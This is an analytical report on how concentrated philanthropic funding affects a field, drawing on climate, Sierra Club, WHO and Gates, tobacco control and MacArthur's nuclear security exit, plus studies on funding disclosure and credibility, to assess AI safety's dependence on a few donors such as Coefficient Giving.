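*Climate Shift* (Nisbet, 2011) traced 1,248 grants, worth about $368 million, made between 2008 and 2010 by nine foundations aligned with the plan. Some records were missing, and the true total may have been above $560 million. Twenty-five organisations received $182 million, 49% of the recorded money, and 14 of them helped lead the push for cap and trade.

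Only $39 million, about 11%, went to work explicitly connected with cap and trade. Another $48 million paid for policy and economic analysis, some of which presumably supported the cap-and-trade bill. So the foundations agreed on one leading policy without spending most of their money on it. They also neglected parts of their own plan. *Design to Win* recommended that donors speed up carbon capture, which traps emissions from power stations and stores them underground, but the foundations gave it little.

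### Why the climate bill failed

In 2007, several large environmental groups joined with companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy to negotiate a bill that both sides could accept. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on one. The campaign was over by mid-2010.

For *The Too Polite Revolution*, a report commissioned by the Rockefeller Family Fund, Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013) interviewed more than 75 people involved in the campaign for the climate bill. They found that most of the campaign's money came from a few foundations and hedge fund owners, who pooled their resources and coordinated their plans. In Bartosiewicz and Miley's view, the donors drew advocacy groups towards "a preordained mission" instead of trusting them to find their own solutions. The bill had little organised support outside Washington.

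In 2013, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol made the related argument that a deal between environmental leaders and companies could not counter the pressure Tea Party activists put on wavering senators in their home states. She wanted the movement to connect its Washington negotiators with organisations that ordinary people belonged to.

Bartosiewicz and Miley accept that donors are only part of the explanation. They also blame rising unemployment, determined opponents, the Republican Party's move to the right, and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Nisbet found in 2011 that public concern about climate change peaked in 2006 and 2007, when unemployment was at its lowest for a decade, and fell as people lost their jobs.

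The Senate's earlier votes also suggest that the bill would have been difficult to pass in any year. Cap-and-trade proposals won 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. In June 2008, before the worst of the financial crisis and before the Tea Party existed, supporters got 48 of the 60 votes they needed to advance a bill. The Democrats then gained seats, but some of their senators came from states that depended on coal.

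The campaign did include some organising. According to Nisbet, a coalition called Clean Energy Works brought together 50 allied groups and employed more than 200 field organisers. Bartosiewicz and Miley's complaint that the Senate campaign began too late therefore seems fairer than a claim that nobody tried to organise.

The type of money mattered as well as the amount. Nisbet estimated that environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, while their conservative and industry opponents spent $259 million. But most of the environmental groups were charities, which can do only limited lobbying. Only 19% of the environmental groups' spending (roughly $75 million) was free of those limits, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' (roughly $173 million). A movement that relies on foundation grants can be well funded but still short of money for lobbying, which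 it needs most in a legislative fight.

The health care law is the best evidence for Skocpol's argument. Congress passed it in March 2010, during the same recession and with no Republican votes. Health Care for America Now, a large coalition of unions and community groups, organised support for it in the states. The comparison is imperfect, because the president made health care his priority and the Senate took it up first. The example also complicates the case against big donors, because it shows that a dominant funder can choose to pay for grassroots organising. One foundation, the Atlantic Philanthropies, gave the coalition more than $25 million.

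The recession and the balance of votes in the Senate may have been enough to defeat the bill whatever the foundations funded, so this evidence doesn't show that they caused its defeat. There is a stronger case that the shared plan left the movement vulnerable, because many of its leading groups had worked for the same bill and all had to find other work at about the same time. *The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) quotes a Packard Foundation officer who came to think the approach had been "too technocratic, too top down".

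### Where the money went after 2010

Nisbet followed up with 2,502 American climate and energy grants that 19 foundations made between 2011 and 2015. They were worth $556.7 million.

| Purpose | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | 151.5 | 27% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | 140.3 | 25% |
| Policies to cut emissions or adapt to warming | 91.4 | 16% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | 72.6 | 13% |
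| Limiting fossil fuels | 69.4 | 12% |
| Cleaner transport | 21.0 | 4% |
| Other low-carbon energy | 10.5 | 2% |

The foundations had listened to some of the criticism. They gave more to cities and states, to adaptation and to low-income communities. They also paid for more mobilisation, though much of that money still went to established organisations. The grants Nisbet classed as public mobilisation add up to about $43 million, or 8% of the total. About $26 million of that went to the Nature Conservancy and to the Partnership Project, a joint venture of the big environmental groups.

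Nisbet writes that 20 organisations received more than half of the money, but the amounts he lists for them total $230 million, or 41%, which is still a large share for 20 groups.

The most striking gap was nuclear power, which none of the 2,502 grants promoted, although many experts thought it would be needed. Opposing it received $175,000. Inside Philanthropy's *Skewed Priorities* points out that the Nathan Cummings Foundation, which paid for Nisbet's research, had also given millions to the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours nuclear power. This is a reason to be careful with his recommendations, but it matters less for the count, which anyone can check against the grant records.

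Treating the 19 foundations in Nisbet's figures as independent gives a concentration index of 0.09, equivalent to 11 equal-sized funders. But eight of them belonged to the *Design to Win* alliance and together made 61% of the grants by value. Counting those eight as one funder raises the index to 0.40, equivalent to two and a half equal-sized funders. The index for AI safety in 2025 was 0.54, equivalent to fewer than two.

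The true figure for those years lies between 0.09 and 0.40. Members of the alliance no longer acted in unison, and Kresge, for example, had become the main funder of adaptation. The higher figure better describes 2008, when members followed the plan most closely. A shared strategy can therefore remove most of the variety that a long list of funders seems to offer, even if every foundation keeps its own endowment and is free to leave.

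Pooling also hid a dependence on one foundation. In Nisbet's records, seven foundations gave ClimateWorks $428 million to distribute as grants, and almost 70% of that came from Packard.

Smaller funders outside the alliance supplied much of the new thinking. The Park Foundation and the Heinz Endowments paid for opposition to fracking, while the Wallace Global Fund supported the campaign to make universities and churches sell their fossil fuel shares. Some of these campaigns may have been mistaken, and Nisbet suspects that the fights over fracking and pipelines deepened the split between the parties. But the movement could try them without first persuading Hewlett or Packard. Small donors could likewise widen the range of ideas in AI safety, even though they do little to protect its total income, as the donor-loss formula showed.

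### The Sierra Club and its donors

The Sierra Club, founded in 1892, had more than half a million paying members by the late 1990s. They elect its board and can force a vote on its policies. Two episodes show what happened when large donors had strong interests in those policies.

The Sierra Club used to support keeping immigration low enough to stabilise the American population. In February 1996 its board voted to take no position on immigration. Eight years later the Los Angeles Times revealed that David Gelbaum, a Californian investor, had given the club more than $100 million. Gelbaum told the newspaper that in 1994 or 1995 he had warned Carl Pope, the club's executive director, that it would "never get a dollar from me" if it came out against immigration. He said he was not yet its largest donor then.

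The donor made an explicit threat and the policy then changed as he wanted, which looks like movement capture, but there is no evidence that the club's leaders would otherwise have kept the old policy. They had other reasons to drop it. California had just fought over Proposition 187, a ballot measure to deny public services to illegal immigrants, and immigration divided the club's members and potential allies. The club's stated reason was that it could do more about population growth by working on its causes worldwide.

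Sierra Club members voted by about 60% to 40% in 1998 to stay neutral on immigration, and in 2004 they heavily defeated a group of board candidates who wanted less of it. Neither vote is a perfect test of whether the policy depended on Gelbaum, because his warning was not yet public. In 2005, when members could have read about the warning, they rejected a call for lower limits by roughly five to one. By then, at least, the policy did not depend on him. In 2013, some years after he had stopped giving, the board went further and endorsed a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants.

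Gelbaum stopped donating in late 2009 because he had put so much of his fortune into clean energy companies that he was short of cash.

The other episode concerned natural gas. Time magazine reported in February 2012 that the club had quietly accepted about $26 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, the head of Chesapeake Energy, and others connected with the company. The money supported the club's campaign against coal power, gas's main competitor. Pope had described gas as a cleaner fuel that could serve as a bridge to renewable energy, while some local chapters were fighting drilling in their areas.

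The club had its own reasons to oppose coal, and gas emits about half as much carbon dioxide as coal when burned, so the gifts look more like channelling than bribery. They may also have made the club's national leaders slower to criticise gas, but the public record is not enough to tell.

Michael Brune, who replaced Pope in 2010, ended the arrangement that August and said this meant giving up about $30 million more. The club later campaigned against gas as well as coal. Bloomberg Philanthropies pledged $50 million to the coal campaign in July 2011, so the campaign lacked a very large backer for less than a year.

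Members' dues help explain how the club could afford to refuse the gas money. If 600,000 people each pay $30, the club receives $18 million a year, while the gas money had averaged about $7 million. Losing it would hurt, but the club would survive. Epoch AI, which gets 96% of its listed gifts from Coefficient Giving, would shrink drastically if it refused that funding.

The club still relied on large donors despite collecting dues. It received $48.9 million of the grants Nisbet recorded, more than twice as much as any other organisation, and Bloomberg and MacArthur supplied $35 million of that for work against coal. The members could stop a donor from dictating policy, but a few donors still strongly influenced which campaign grew. Members could also object only to donations they knew about, and the club's leaders kept the gas money out of public view for as long as they were taking it.

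### Gates and Breakthrough Energy

In March 2025, Breakthrough Energy, the climate organisation that Bill Gates founded, laid off dozens of people. It ended its public policy work in the United States and Europe and cut the staff who worked with other climate groups. Its investments in clean energy companies continued, and a spokesperson said Gates was as committed as ever to clean energy innovation.

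That October, shortly before the annual United Nations climate conference, Gates published a memo arguing that climate change was serious but would not end civilisation. He wanted governments and donors to focus less on near-term emissions targets and more on reducing poverty and disease, which already received far more of his foundation's money. The memo makes the layoffs look like part of a change in priorities. But Republicans had just taken control of the White House and Congress, and a donor who cared as much as ever about the climate might also have decided that lobbying them was a waste of money.

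The staff lost their jobs at once, but the effect on other organisations is slower to appear. American non-profits could file their 2025 tax returns as late as November 2026. Even recent research on how funders react to political shocks uses data that end too early. *Climate Philanthropy Under Pressure* (Evard, 2025) examined 73,708 grants by five large foundations, the latest from 2023.

Climate groups had more alternative funders than most AI safety groups would have if Good Ventures left. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped*, foundations' climate giving more than doubled between 2015 and 2020, to $1.9 billion a year. Jeff Bezos then promised $10 billion over ten years, and his first $1.4 billion in grants exceeded what ClimateWorks had given in 14 years. But all of these donors faced the same hostile government in 2025, so a policy group that lost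 Gates's money may have found that other funders were also reconsidering policy work.

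## Historical cases: public health and nuclear security

Researchers have tracked much of Bill Gates's global health giving grant by grant. His foundation is still the leading private donor in the field, so its record is mainly evidence of how a major donor affects priorities. American tobacco control and nuclear security are better evidence of what happens when a major donor leaves, because each field lost its largest foundation funder.

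### The Gates Foundation and the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency that advises governments on health. In the early 1970s, 75% of its revenue came from the dues that member states pay according to their wealth and population. According to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*, voluntary contributions now make up 90%, and donors earmark roughly 90% of those, so donors decide the purpose of about four-fifths of WHO's income.

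The Gates Foundation supplied 9.5% of WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023, more than any other donor except the US government. Kennedy found in *The Gates Foundation's grants to the World Health Organization, 1998-2022* that the foundation had earmarked all 535 of its grants. But if four-fifths of WHO's income was earmarked in those years, the foundation accounted for only about 12% of the earmarked money, and governments accounted for most of the rest.

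The foundation's share is much larger in some subjects than in others. Kennedy's later study covers 640 grants, worth $5.5 billion, from 2000 to 2024. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants from donor organisations* reports that almost 60% of the money went to polio, 0.7% to strengthening health systems and 0.2% to water and sanitation. In 2022 and 2023 the foundation paid for 56.5% of WHO's polio work. WHO's polio staff therefore depend on the Gates Foundation about as heavily as AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving in 2026, while WHO's sanitation staff hardly depend on the foundation.

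Kennedy's team argues that this skews WHO's priorities, since chronic conditions such as heart disease cause 74% of deaths worldwide but received less than 1% of the foundation's money. This looks more like channelling than capture, because WHO's member states adopted the goal of eradicating polio in 1988, long before Gates was paying for it. Kennedy's team puts much of the blame on the member states, which for four decades failed to raise their dues in line with WHO's needs.

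The Gates Foundation largely agrees. A spokesperson told CIDRAP that governments should fund and lead WHO, and that the foundation hoped its small share would shrink. But American cuts have since made the foundation WHO's largest single funder, according to Swissinfo's *How funding cuts shook up the World Health Organization* (2026). In 2022, member states agreed to raise their dues gradually from 16% of the core budget in 2020–21, by WHO's figures, to half by 2030–31.

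### Where the health grants went

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2009) examined 1,094 grants, worth $8.95 billion, that the foundation made between 1998 and 2007. Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. International bodies received 40% of the total. Of the remainder, 82% went to recipients in the United States and 5% to those in low- and middle-income countries.

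PATH, a non-profit in the foundation's home city of Seattle, received $949 million, mostly for medical research and development. Its annual spending rose from less than $20 million to over $150 million in about a decade. McCoy and colleagues wondered whether some such organisations were agents of the foundation rather than independent grantees. They also thought the foundation chose grants largely through personal networks, with little independent peer review.

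Malaria researchers with large Gates awards disputed both the figures and the criticism in a letter to the Lancet, *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation*. McCoy and colleagues had counted only the first recipient of each grant, a limitation they acknowledged. The malaria researchers replied that in six programmes classed as American or European, most of the money was passed on to developing countries. They also described a rigorous review process. As grantees, they had a reason to defend the foundation, but they were well placed to know where their own money went.

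It is harder to tell whether the foundation chose the right diseases. McCoy and colleagues cite a study in which four large funders, including the foundation, spent $1,029 for each death from HIV/AIDS in 2005 and $3.21 for each death from non-communicable disease. A large gap could be sensible if a dollar prevents more deaths from HIV than from heart disease. McCoy and colleagues worried more about the foundation's enthusiasm for new technology when many people could not get existing medicines, though they found that 42% of the money went to health care or buying medical supplies.

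GAVI, an alliance that helps poor countries buy vaccines, received $1.5 billion of the grants in the study, half of it in a single award in 1999. According to *Agencies* (2011), a short news report, GAVI's vaccinations prevented several million child deaths in a decade. Governments also funded GAVI, but if the foundation deserves even a tenth of the credit, it helped save several hundred thousand children. A critic who judges donors by results would have to show that a less concentrated set of funders could have done better.

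### Kochi's memo on malaria

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria programme, complained about the Gates Foundation in a memo to his director-general, which McNeil (2008) reported in *Gates Foundation's Influence Criticized*. Kochi thought the foundation's money was crucial but that its dominance threatened the diversity of scientific opinion. The foundation had put about $1.2 billion into malaria research since 2000, whereas the whole world had spent as little as $84 million a year in the late 1990s.

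Kochi described leading malaria scientists as a "cartel" whose research funding was linked. He argued that each had an interest in protecting the others' work, so independent reviews of research proposals were becoming hard to get. Reviews can lose their independence this way without any instructions from the donor. If one donor supports 70% of a field's qualified reviewers, three reviewers picked at random will all depend on that donor about a third of the time (0.7³ = 0.34). If it supports 20%, the chance is under 1%.

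Kochi's main example was giving babies an older malaria drug at the same time as their routine vaccinations. WHO's scientists had doubts about this treatment, and Kochi wrote that their doubts met "intense and aggressive opposition" from the foundation and the scientists it paid.

Tadataka Yamada, the Gates Foundation's head of global health, replied that the foundation encouraged outside review and did not hold scientists captive. WHO's spokeswoman said the memo expressed one department's view, and that the committees that set WHO's policies included people without Gates funding. Kochi's career suggests why few officials put such complaints in writing. He had earlier lost his job running WHO's tuberculosis work, partly because he had offended donors.

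The treatment cut malaria attacks by 59% in its first trial. Later trials suggested a reduction of 20% to 33% and found no effect on deaths. WHO's advisers decided in 2008 that the evidence did not justify widespread use. The Gates Foundation then asked the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific body, for an independent assessment, and the institute's committee judged the treatment worth further investment. A member of the research consortium the foundation had funded later succeeded Kochi. In 2010 WHO recommended the treatment for places with heavy malaria transmission and little resistance to the drug.

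The same foundation had funded the trials and requested the second opinion, which could support Kochi's view. But WHO's recommendation was narrow, and its scientists could have reached it by weighing a growing body of evidence in the ordinary way. Any influence the foundation had over experts did not extend to health ministries. For years, Sierra Leone was the only country to adopt the treatment, according to MESA's *New WHO recommendations for perennial malaria chemoprevention in young children (PMC)* (2022).

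The foundation also gave $105 million to create an institute at the University of Washington that would compare treatments and rank health systems, which WHO regarded as its own job. The institute's director, Christopher Murray, defended the arrangement by saying that WHO came under pressure from its member countries. An agency that rates governments does have a conflict of interest when those governments fund it. The institute avoided that conflict but depended on the foundation's money instead.

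### The March of Dimes

Americans had earlier paid for the fight against polio with many small gifts. President Franklin Roosevelt, who had been diagnosed with polio, founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938. The comedian Eddie Cantor asked radio listeners to mail dimes (ten-cent coins) to the White House, and more than two million arrived. The appeal, and eventually the charity, became known as the March of Dimes. Small gifts like these paid for Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine and for a 1954 trial of about 1.8 million children. The government licensed the vaccine in 1955.

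No single donor could have stopped this work by withdrawing support, but the people who sent dimes did not choose the research. Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, ran the charity and relied on a small group of scientific advisers. They funded both Salk and his rival Albert Sabin, who was developing a different kind of vaccine. Polio research was varied because the advisers were willing to back competing approaches, not because the charity had many donors.

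Donations from small donors were also correlated, because most of these donors gave to fight polio. A successful vaccine removed that reason for all of them at once, and in 1958 the March of Dimes turned to birth defects. Until then it could point to children in leg braces when raising money, and AI safety fundraisers have no equivalent.

### Tobacco control after 2003

Between 1991 and 2009 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, an American health foundation, spent nearly $700 million on reducing smoking. Its largest programme, SmokeLess States, used $99 million to support state coalitions that campaigned for tobacco taxes and smoking bans. Open Philanthropy's *BJS Tobacco Report 7/2013* (2013), a rough draft history of this work, concludes that other foundations made only limited contributions.

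In 2003 the foundation's new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind the programmes down and concentrate on obesity. A patron can evidently leave a successful cause just because a new leader prefers another one. The foundation still had money, and later committed $1 billion to preventing childhood obesity, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Childhood Obesity*.

#### What closed and what survived

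SmokeLess States ended in 2004. The state coalitions tended to fade once their funding stopped, but the laws they had campaigned for stayed in force. Smoking bans covered almost nobody in 1990, but by July 2010 they covered 61% of Americans in workplaces and 74% in restaurants.

Chaloupka (2011) estimated that smoke-free laws, tobacco taxes and other price rises had reduced the number of American smokers by 5.3 million by 2010, with higher prices responsible for about 70% of the reduction. He had received grants from the foundation and made the estimate for its own retrospective, but economists have much other evidence that people smoke less when cigarettes cost more.

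His estimate measures what the policies achieved, not how much the foundation did to bring them about. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *The Tobacco Campaigns* (2011) acknowledges that the credit can't be divided between the foundation and its partners. Some of those partners had started well before it. According to Bridgespan's *Audacious Philanthropy Tobacco Control*, more than 500 towns and cities had passed laws to protect non-smokers by 1992, when the foundation was just beginning its tobacco work. The non-smokers' rights groups behind many of these laws relied largely on donations from concerned citizens.

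The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a national advocacy group founded in 1996, survived a large cut in the foundation's funding. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tobacco Road Block* reports that the foundation had been paying $10 million of the group's $15 million annual budget, and then promised $14 million over the next three years. That was less than $5 million a year, so the group had to replace more than a third of its income.

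Michael Bloomberg helped to fill the gap. He announced $125 million for tobacco control in 2006 and chose the Campaign as one of the organisations to carry out the work, so the group replaced one patron with another. Bridgespan's *The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids* puts the group's annual spending at between $16 million and $50 million in 2024 dollars. Bloomberg's money was for low- and middle-income countries, so it could not revive the coalitions in American states.

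The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation eventually returned to tobacco control, but a coalition that closed in 2005 could not have planned on that. CCHE's *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025) describes a ten-year strategy that supports groups working with the people whom tobacco harms most, including Black and Native Americans.

#### The settlement money

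Public money could in principle have replaced the foundation's grants many times over. In 1998 the big cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years to settle lawsuits. The leaders of the National Governors Association promised to spend "a significant portion" on health, education and help for smokers who wanted to quit, but the agreement did not require it. According to *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004), 24 states had cut their tobacco prevention budgets by October 2003, and the cuts affected several of the most successful programmes.

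Around the end of the decade, state spending on prevention fell by another 21% in two years, to $567 million. Spending on "Truth", a national advertising campaign that the settlement had paid for, fell from $104 million in 2000 to $35 million in 2009.

*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* found that states receiving larger settlement payments tended to have weaker tobacco control. One likely reason is that legislatures diverted the money to other uses. Voters in some states had tried to prevent this. *State tobacco control expenditures and tax paid cigarette sales* lists Massachusetts and Arizona among the states where ballot measures raised tobacco taxes and set aside part of the revenue for prevention. Yet both were among the four states whose tobacco control fell furthest behind between 1999 and 2006, partly because of budget cuts.

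The settlement probably did more good by raising prices. The companies charged smokers more to pay the states, and legislatures didn't have to vote for the increase every year.

The decline in smoking stalled between 2004 and 2009. The foundation's departure may have contributed, but states were cutting their own, much larger programmes in the same years, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

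### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

Nuclear security is a closer comparison to AI safety than tobacco, because it is a small field that tries to prevent a catastrophe. Its researchers and campaigners study weapons policy, advise governments and keep unofficial contacts open between rival countries. The MacArthur Foundation began funding international security in 1984. Its *Nuclear Challenges* reports $460 million in nuclear grants over three decades, and $100 million for a programme from 2015 to 2020.

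MacArthur estimated that it supplied about 45% of philanthropic funding for non-profits working on nuclear issues. If that share applied to its 2015–2020 programme, which averaged roughly $17 million a year, these non-profits received about $37 million a year from philanthropy in total, less than a quarter of Coefficient Giving's single grant to Resolution.

MacArthur announced in early 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear security in 2023. It had always meant the programme to be temporary. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, a review had concluded that the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in time. Donors who expect measurable progress may struggle to find it in any field where success means that a disaster doesn't happen.

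#### The final grants

MacArthur spent another $30 million on what it called capstone grants, or about $10 million a year. The money had four purposes:

- bringing a more diverse group of people into the field
- challenging the theory of nuclear deterrence
- studying how nuclear and climate issues interact
- supporting the field's main organisations and diplomatic dialogues.

Only the last of these was directly about keeping existing organisations going. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees* lists 14 final grants, worth over $6 million, and nine of the recipients got money for diversity and inclusion. New people may bring new ideas and new donors. But a director about to lose a main funder would probably have chosen unrestricted money, and MacArthur was still setting priorities as it left the field.

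Some grantees used the time to prepare for the end of their funding. The MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* describes one that persuaded an individual donor to match its multi-year grant for general support. Another proposed putting its final award into an endowment for a permanent fellowship. Few groups could afford to do this. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, a fellowship costing $100,000 a year needs $2.5 million.

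#### How much other donors replaced

An evaluation published by MacArthur found that many of the field's core organisations had made progress in finding new money and dealing with financial instability. "Progress" could mean anything from gaining one new donor to replacing all of MacArthur's funding, and an evaluation of grantees is likely to miss people who had already left for other work. The evaluators wrote that MacArthur had ended the programme at "a sensitive moment", when global risks were rising. Russia launched its full invasion of Ukraine about a year after MacArthur gave notice, and the foundation kept to its timetable.

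MacArthur was closing several other large programmes in the same few years. Grantees interviewed for Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* were grateful for the foundation's help in finding new funders, but they said the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties because it had so few other donors.

Toma (2022) gives the clearest estimate of the gap, expecting the field to be short by about $5 million a year after 2023, even with new funders such as Longview Philanthropy. This implies that other donors would replace about half of the $10 million a year that MacArthur was then giving, or about 70% of the earlier $17 million. Toma made this forecast before the grants ended, so it does not establish how much donors had replaced by 2025 or 2026.

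Toma thought that replacing MacArthur's funding would not be enough, because the field had been short of money before MacArthur left. She also argued that large commitments over several years let organisations try new approaches in a way that small, restricted grants do not. Five donors giving $1 million each for named projects may therefore be a poor substitute for one donor giving $5 million in general support, even though their concentration index is much lower.

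Longview is also one of the larger AI safety funders in Manifund's table. The two fields therefore share some advisers and probably some donors, so a scandal or crash that hurt one could also hurt the other.

Another large foundation had left nuclear security before MacArthur did. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) evaluates a programme that Hewlett started in 2008 and intended to be temporary. The programme made its last grants in 2014. Both foundations had reasonable plans for leaving, but when MacArthur left, its grantees could no longer turn to Hewlett's programme.

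### Planned and sudden exits

Notice is most useful when the remaining donors can afford to replace the one that is leaving. Suppose that donor supplied a share s of the money, and the others want to replace a fraction f of what it gave. They must increase their own giving by:

f × s / (1 − s)

The table shows how much the other funders would have to increase their giving to replace half of the lost money.

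| Funder | Recipient | Share of money | Increase needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | WHO | about 20% | 13% |
| MacArthur | Nuclear non-profits | 45% | 41% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | AI safety | 54% | 59% |
| Robert Wood Johnson | Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids | 67% | 100% |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | AI safety | 72% | 129% |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI (listed gifts) | 96% | 1,200% |

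If a donor that provides 72% of a field's funding leaves, the percentage increase in giving that other donors need to replace it is about three times what it would be for a donor that provides 45%. If Coefficient Giving's donors had all left AI safety in 2025, replacing their funding to the extent that Toma expected for nuclear security would have been far more difficult.

The American withdrawal from WHO shows that even a modest share of funding can be hard to replace. President Trump ordered the withdrawal in January 2025, to take effect a year later, but the government froze much of its foreign aid spending before then. Swissinfo reports an immediate gap of about $600 million through the end of 2025. WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth and expected its staff to fall from 9,401 to 7,360 by June 2026.

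Under the formula, other donors could have replaced all of WHO's American funding by giving 25% more. China and Switzerland promised extra money, but Germany and Britain were cutting their global health budgets at the same time as the United States. WHO closed much of the gap by cutting staff.

MacArthur's grantees were better off because their funding continued for almost three years after the foundation announced it was leaving. WHO formally had a year's notice but lost money almost at once, and FTX's grantees had about a week's notice. The date of the last payment matters more to an organisation than the date the donor announces its exit.

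The state tobacco coalitions had time, but they had no comparable donor to turn to and did not survive. Smoking bans lasted because governments enforce them, so they don't depend on annual grants. Tobacco taxes also lasted, but inflation erodes a tax set in dollars. At 3% inflation, a tax of $1 a packet is worth only 55 cents after 20 years, so somebody has to campaign to raise it.

Public budgets proved less reliable than laws. The states had enough tobacco settlement money to pay for prevention but spent most of it on other things, and the US government stopped supporting WHO for political reasons. Relying on many small donors worked for polio and for the early non-smokers' groups, because supporters could see the harm for themselves.

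If their donor stopped funding them, AI safety groups that had helped to pass a law could leave that law behind. A laboratory studying how language models work could leave its published papers and the people it had trained, but its research would stop. Legal protections can also lapse when few people are left to defend them. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, two years after most of MacArthur's funding had ended.

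## Surveys, experiments and political attacks: effects on credibility

A donor can make a grantee's work less credible even if the donor never interferes or withdraws funding. Most experiments on this effect come from medicine, where drug companies pay for many trials of their own products.

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, sent 503 internists (specialists in adult medicine) abstracts describing trials of three made-up drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied the quality of each trial and what the abstract disclosed about the trial's funding. The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they were half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry had funded the trial as when the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, had funded it. Kesselheim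 and colleagues concluded that industry funding lowered the doctors' belief in a trial whatever its quality.

NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that these doctors knew the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosure. Some may have given the answer they thought a careful doctor should give. Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, reduced this problem by showing 354 French general practitioners abstracts of real trials, without telling them that some versions named the funder and others did not. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence was 0.2 points higher when the abstract named the drug company that had paid, and 0.4 points lower when it also listed the authors' ties to the company. Both differences could easily be chance, but the study had only enough doctors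 to detect a large effect, so it may have missed a smaller one.

*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, an experiment with Dutch psychiatrists, also found that disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable they considered a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic drug. They were more critical when the drug appeared to work.

The three results may be compatible. A doctor who assumes that drug companies pay for most drug trials learns little from a disclosure that confirms this, but may be pleasantly surprised to see the NIH named instead.

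*The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of conflicts on academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Respondents read a research finding and rated how much they believed it. They then learned something about the author, the funding or the data, and reported how this changed their trust. Conflicts of interest reduced trust by 28% on average.

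| What respondents learned | Average change in trust |
|---|---|
| The company that supplied the data could review the paper before release | −52% |
| The author had a consulting fee from an interested company | −40% |
| The author had a research grant from an interested company | −34% |
| The data belonged to an interested company | −20% |
| The author belonged to a political party and gave it money | −17% |
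| The data were public | +4% |
| The company that supplied the data had waived its right to review | +12% |

These percentages are less precise than they look. Respondents chose from seven phrases, and the researchers counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall and "seriously" less as 50%. Asking people how much a disclosure changes their trust also suggests to them that it should. The ranking of the conflicts is probably more reliable than the sizes of the effects.

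Most AI safety groups live on grants, so the grant result fits them best. But the funder in that example was a company using the trading strategy under study, and a patron with no financial interest in the findings might reduce trust less. Among leading economists, a $10,000 grant cut trust by 21%, and a $1 million grant cut it by only 32%. If readers of AI safety research react the same way, a group that halves its dependence on a patron may regain little trust, because readers would be responding mostly to the fact of the funding, not the amount.

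Credibility fell most when a company had the right to review a paper. Evaluators need access to AI companies' models, and if a company asked for a veto over publication in return, this could hurt an evaluator's credibility more than any grant would.

A donor's politics may also affect credibility. Barrios and colleagues found that Republicans tended to distrust Democratic authors regardless of their findings. Moskovitz has been a major donor to Democrats, so some Republicans may discount his grantees' work even when they would like its conclusions.

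There is less evidence about other kinds of donor. Kimin Eom of the Australian National University said that a US study had found that information about scientists' financial motives lowers trust in science. Responsible Statecraft (2022) reported a poll in which the public wanted think tanks to reveal their donors, and argued that doing so would make think tanks more credible. However, people can want disclosure and still lose trust when they see what it reveals, as most of Barrios's respondents did.

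No published experiment appears to have tested how naming AI safety's donors affects the credibility of the work they fund. Researchers could do this cheaply by showing people the same evaluation of an AI model and varying whether the last line names Good Ventures, OpenAI, a government or no funder.

### The charges against the donors

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was helping to pay for AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would focus lawmakers' attention on remote catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the largest AI companies. Open Philanthropy did help pay the fellows, but that does not show that it told them what to advise. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping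 to pay for AI fellows in the Senate.

David Sacks made a much broader charge in 2025, blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for public distrust of AI. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately alleged in October that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Safety groups replied that Silicon Valley was trying to intimidate its critics.

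The attacks grew much heavier after 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning about AI that drew more than 170 million views. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a series of statements by American officials that month. The Department of War called for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the Pentagon's head of research called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

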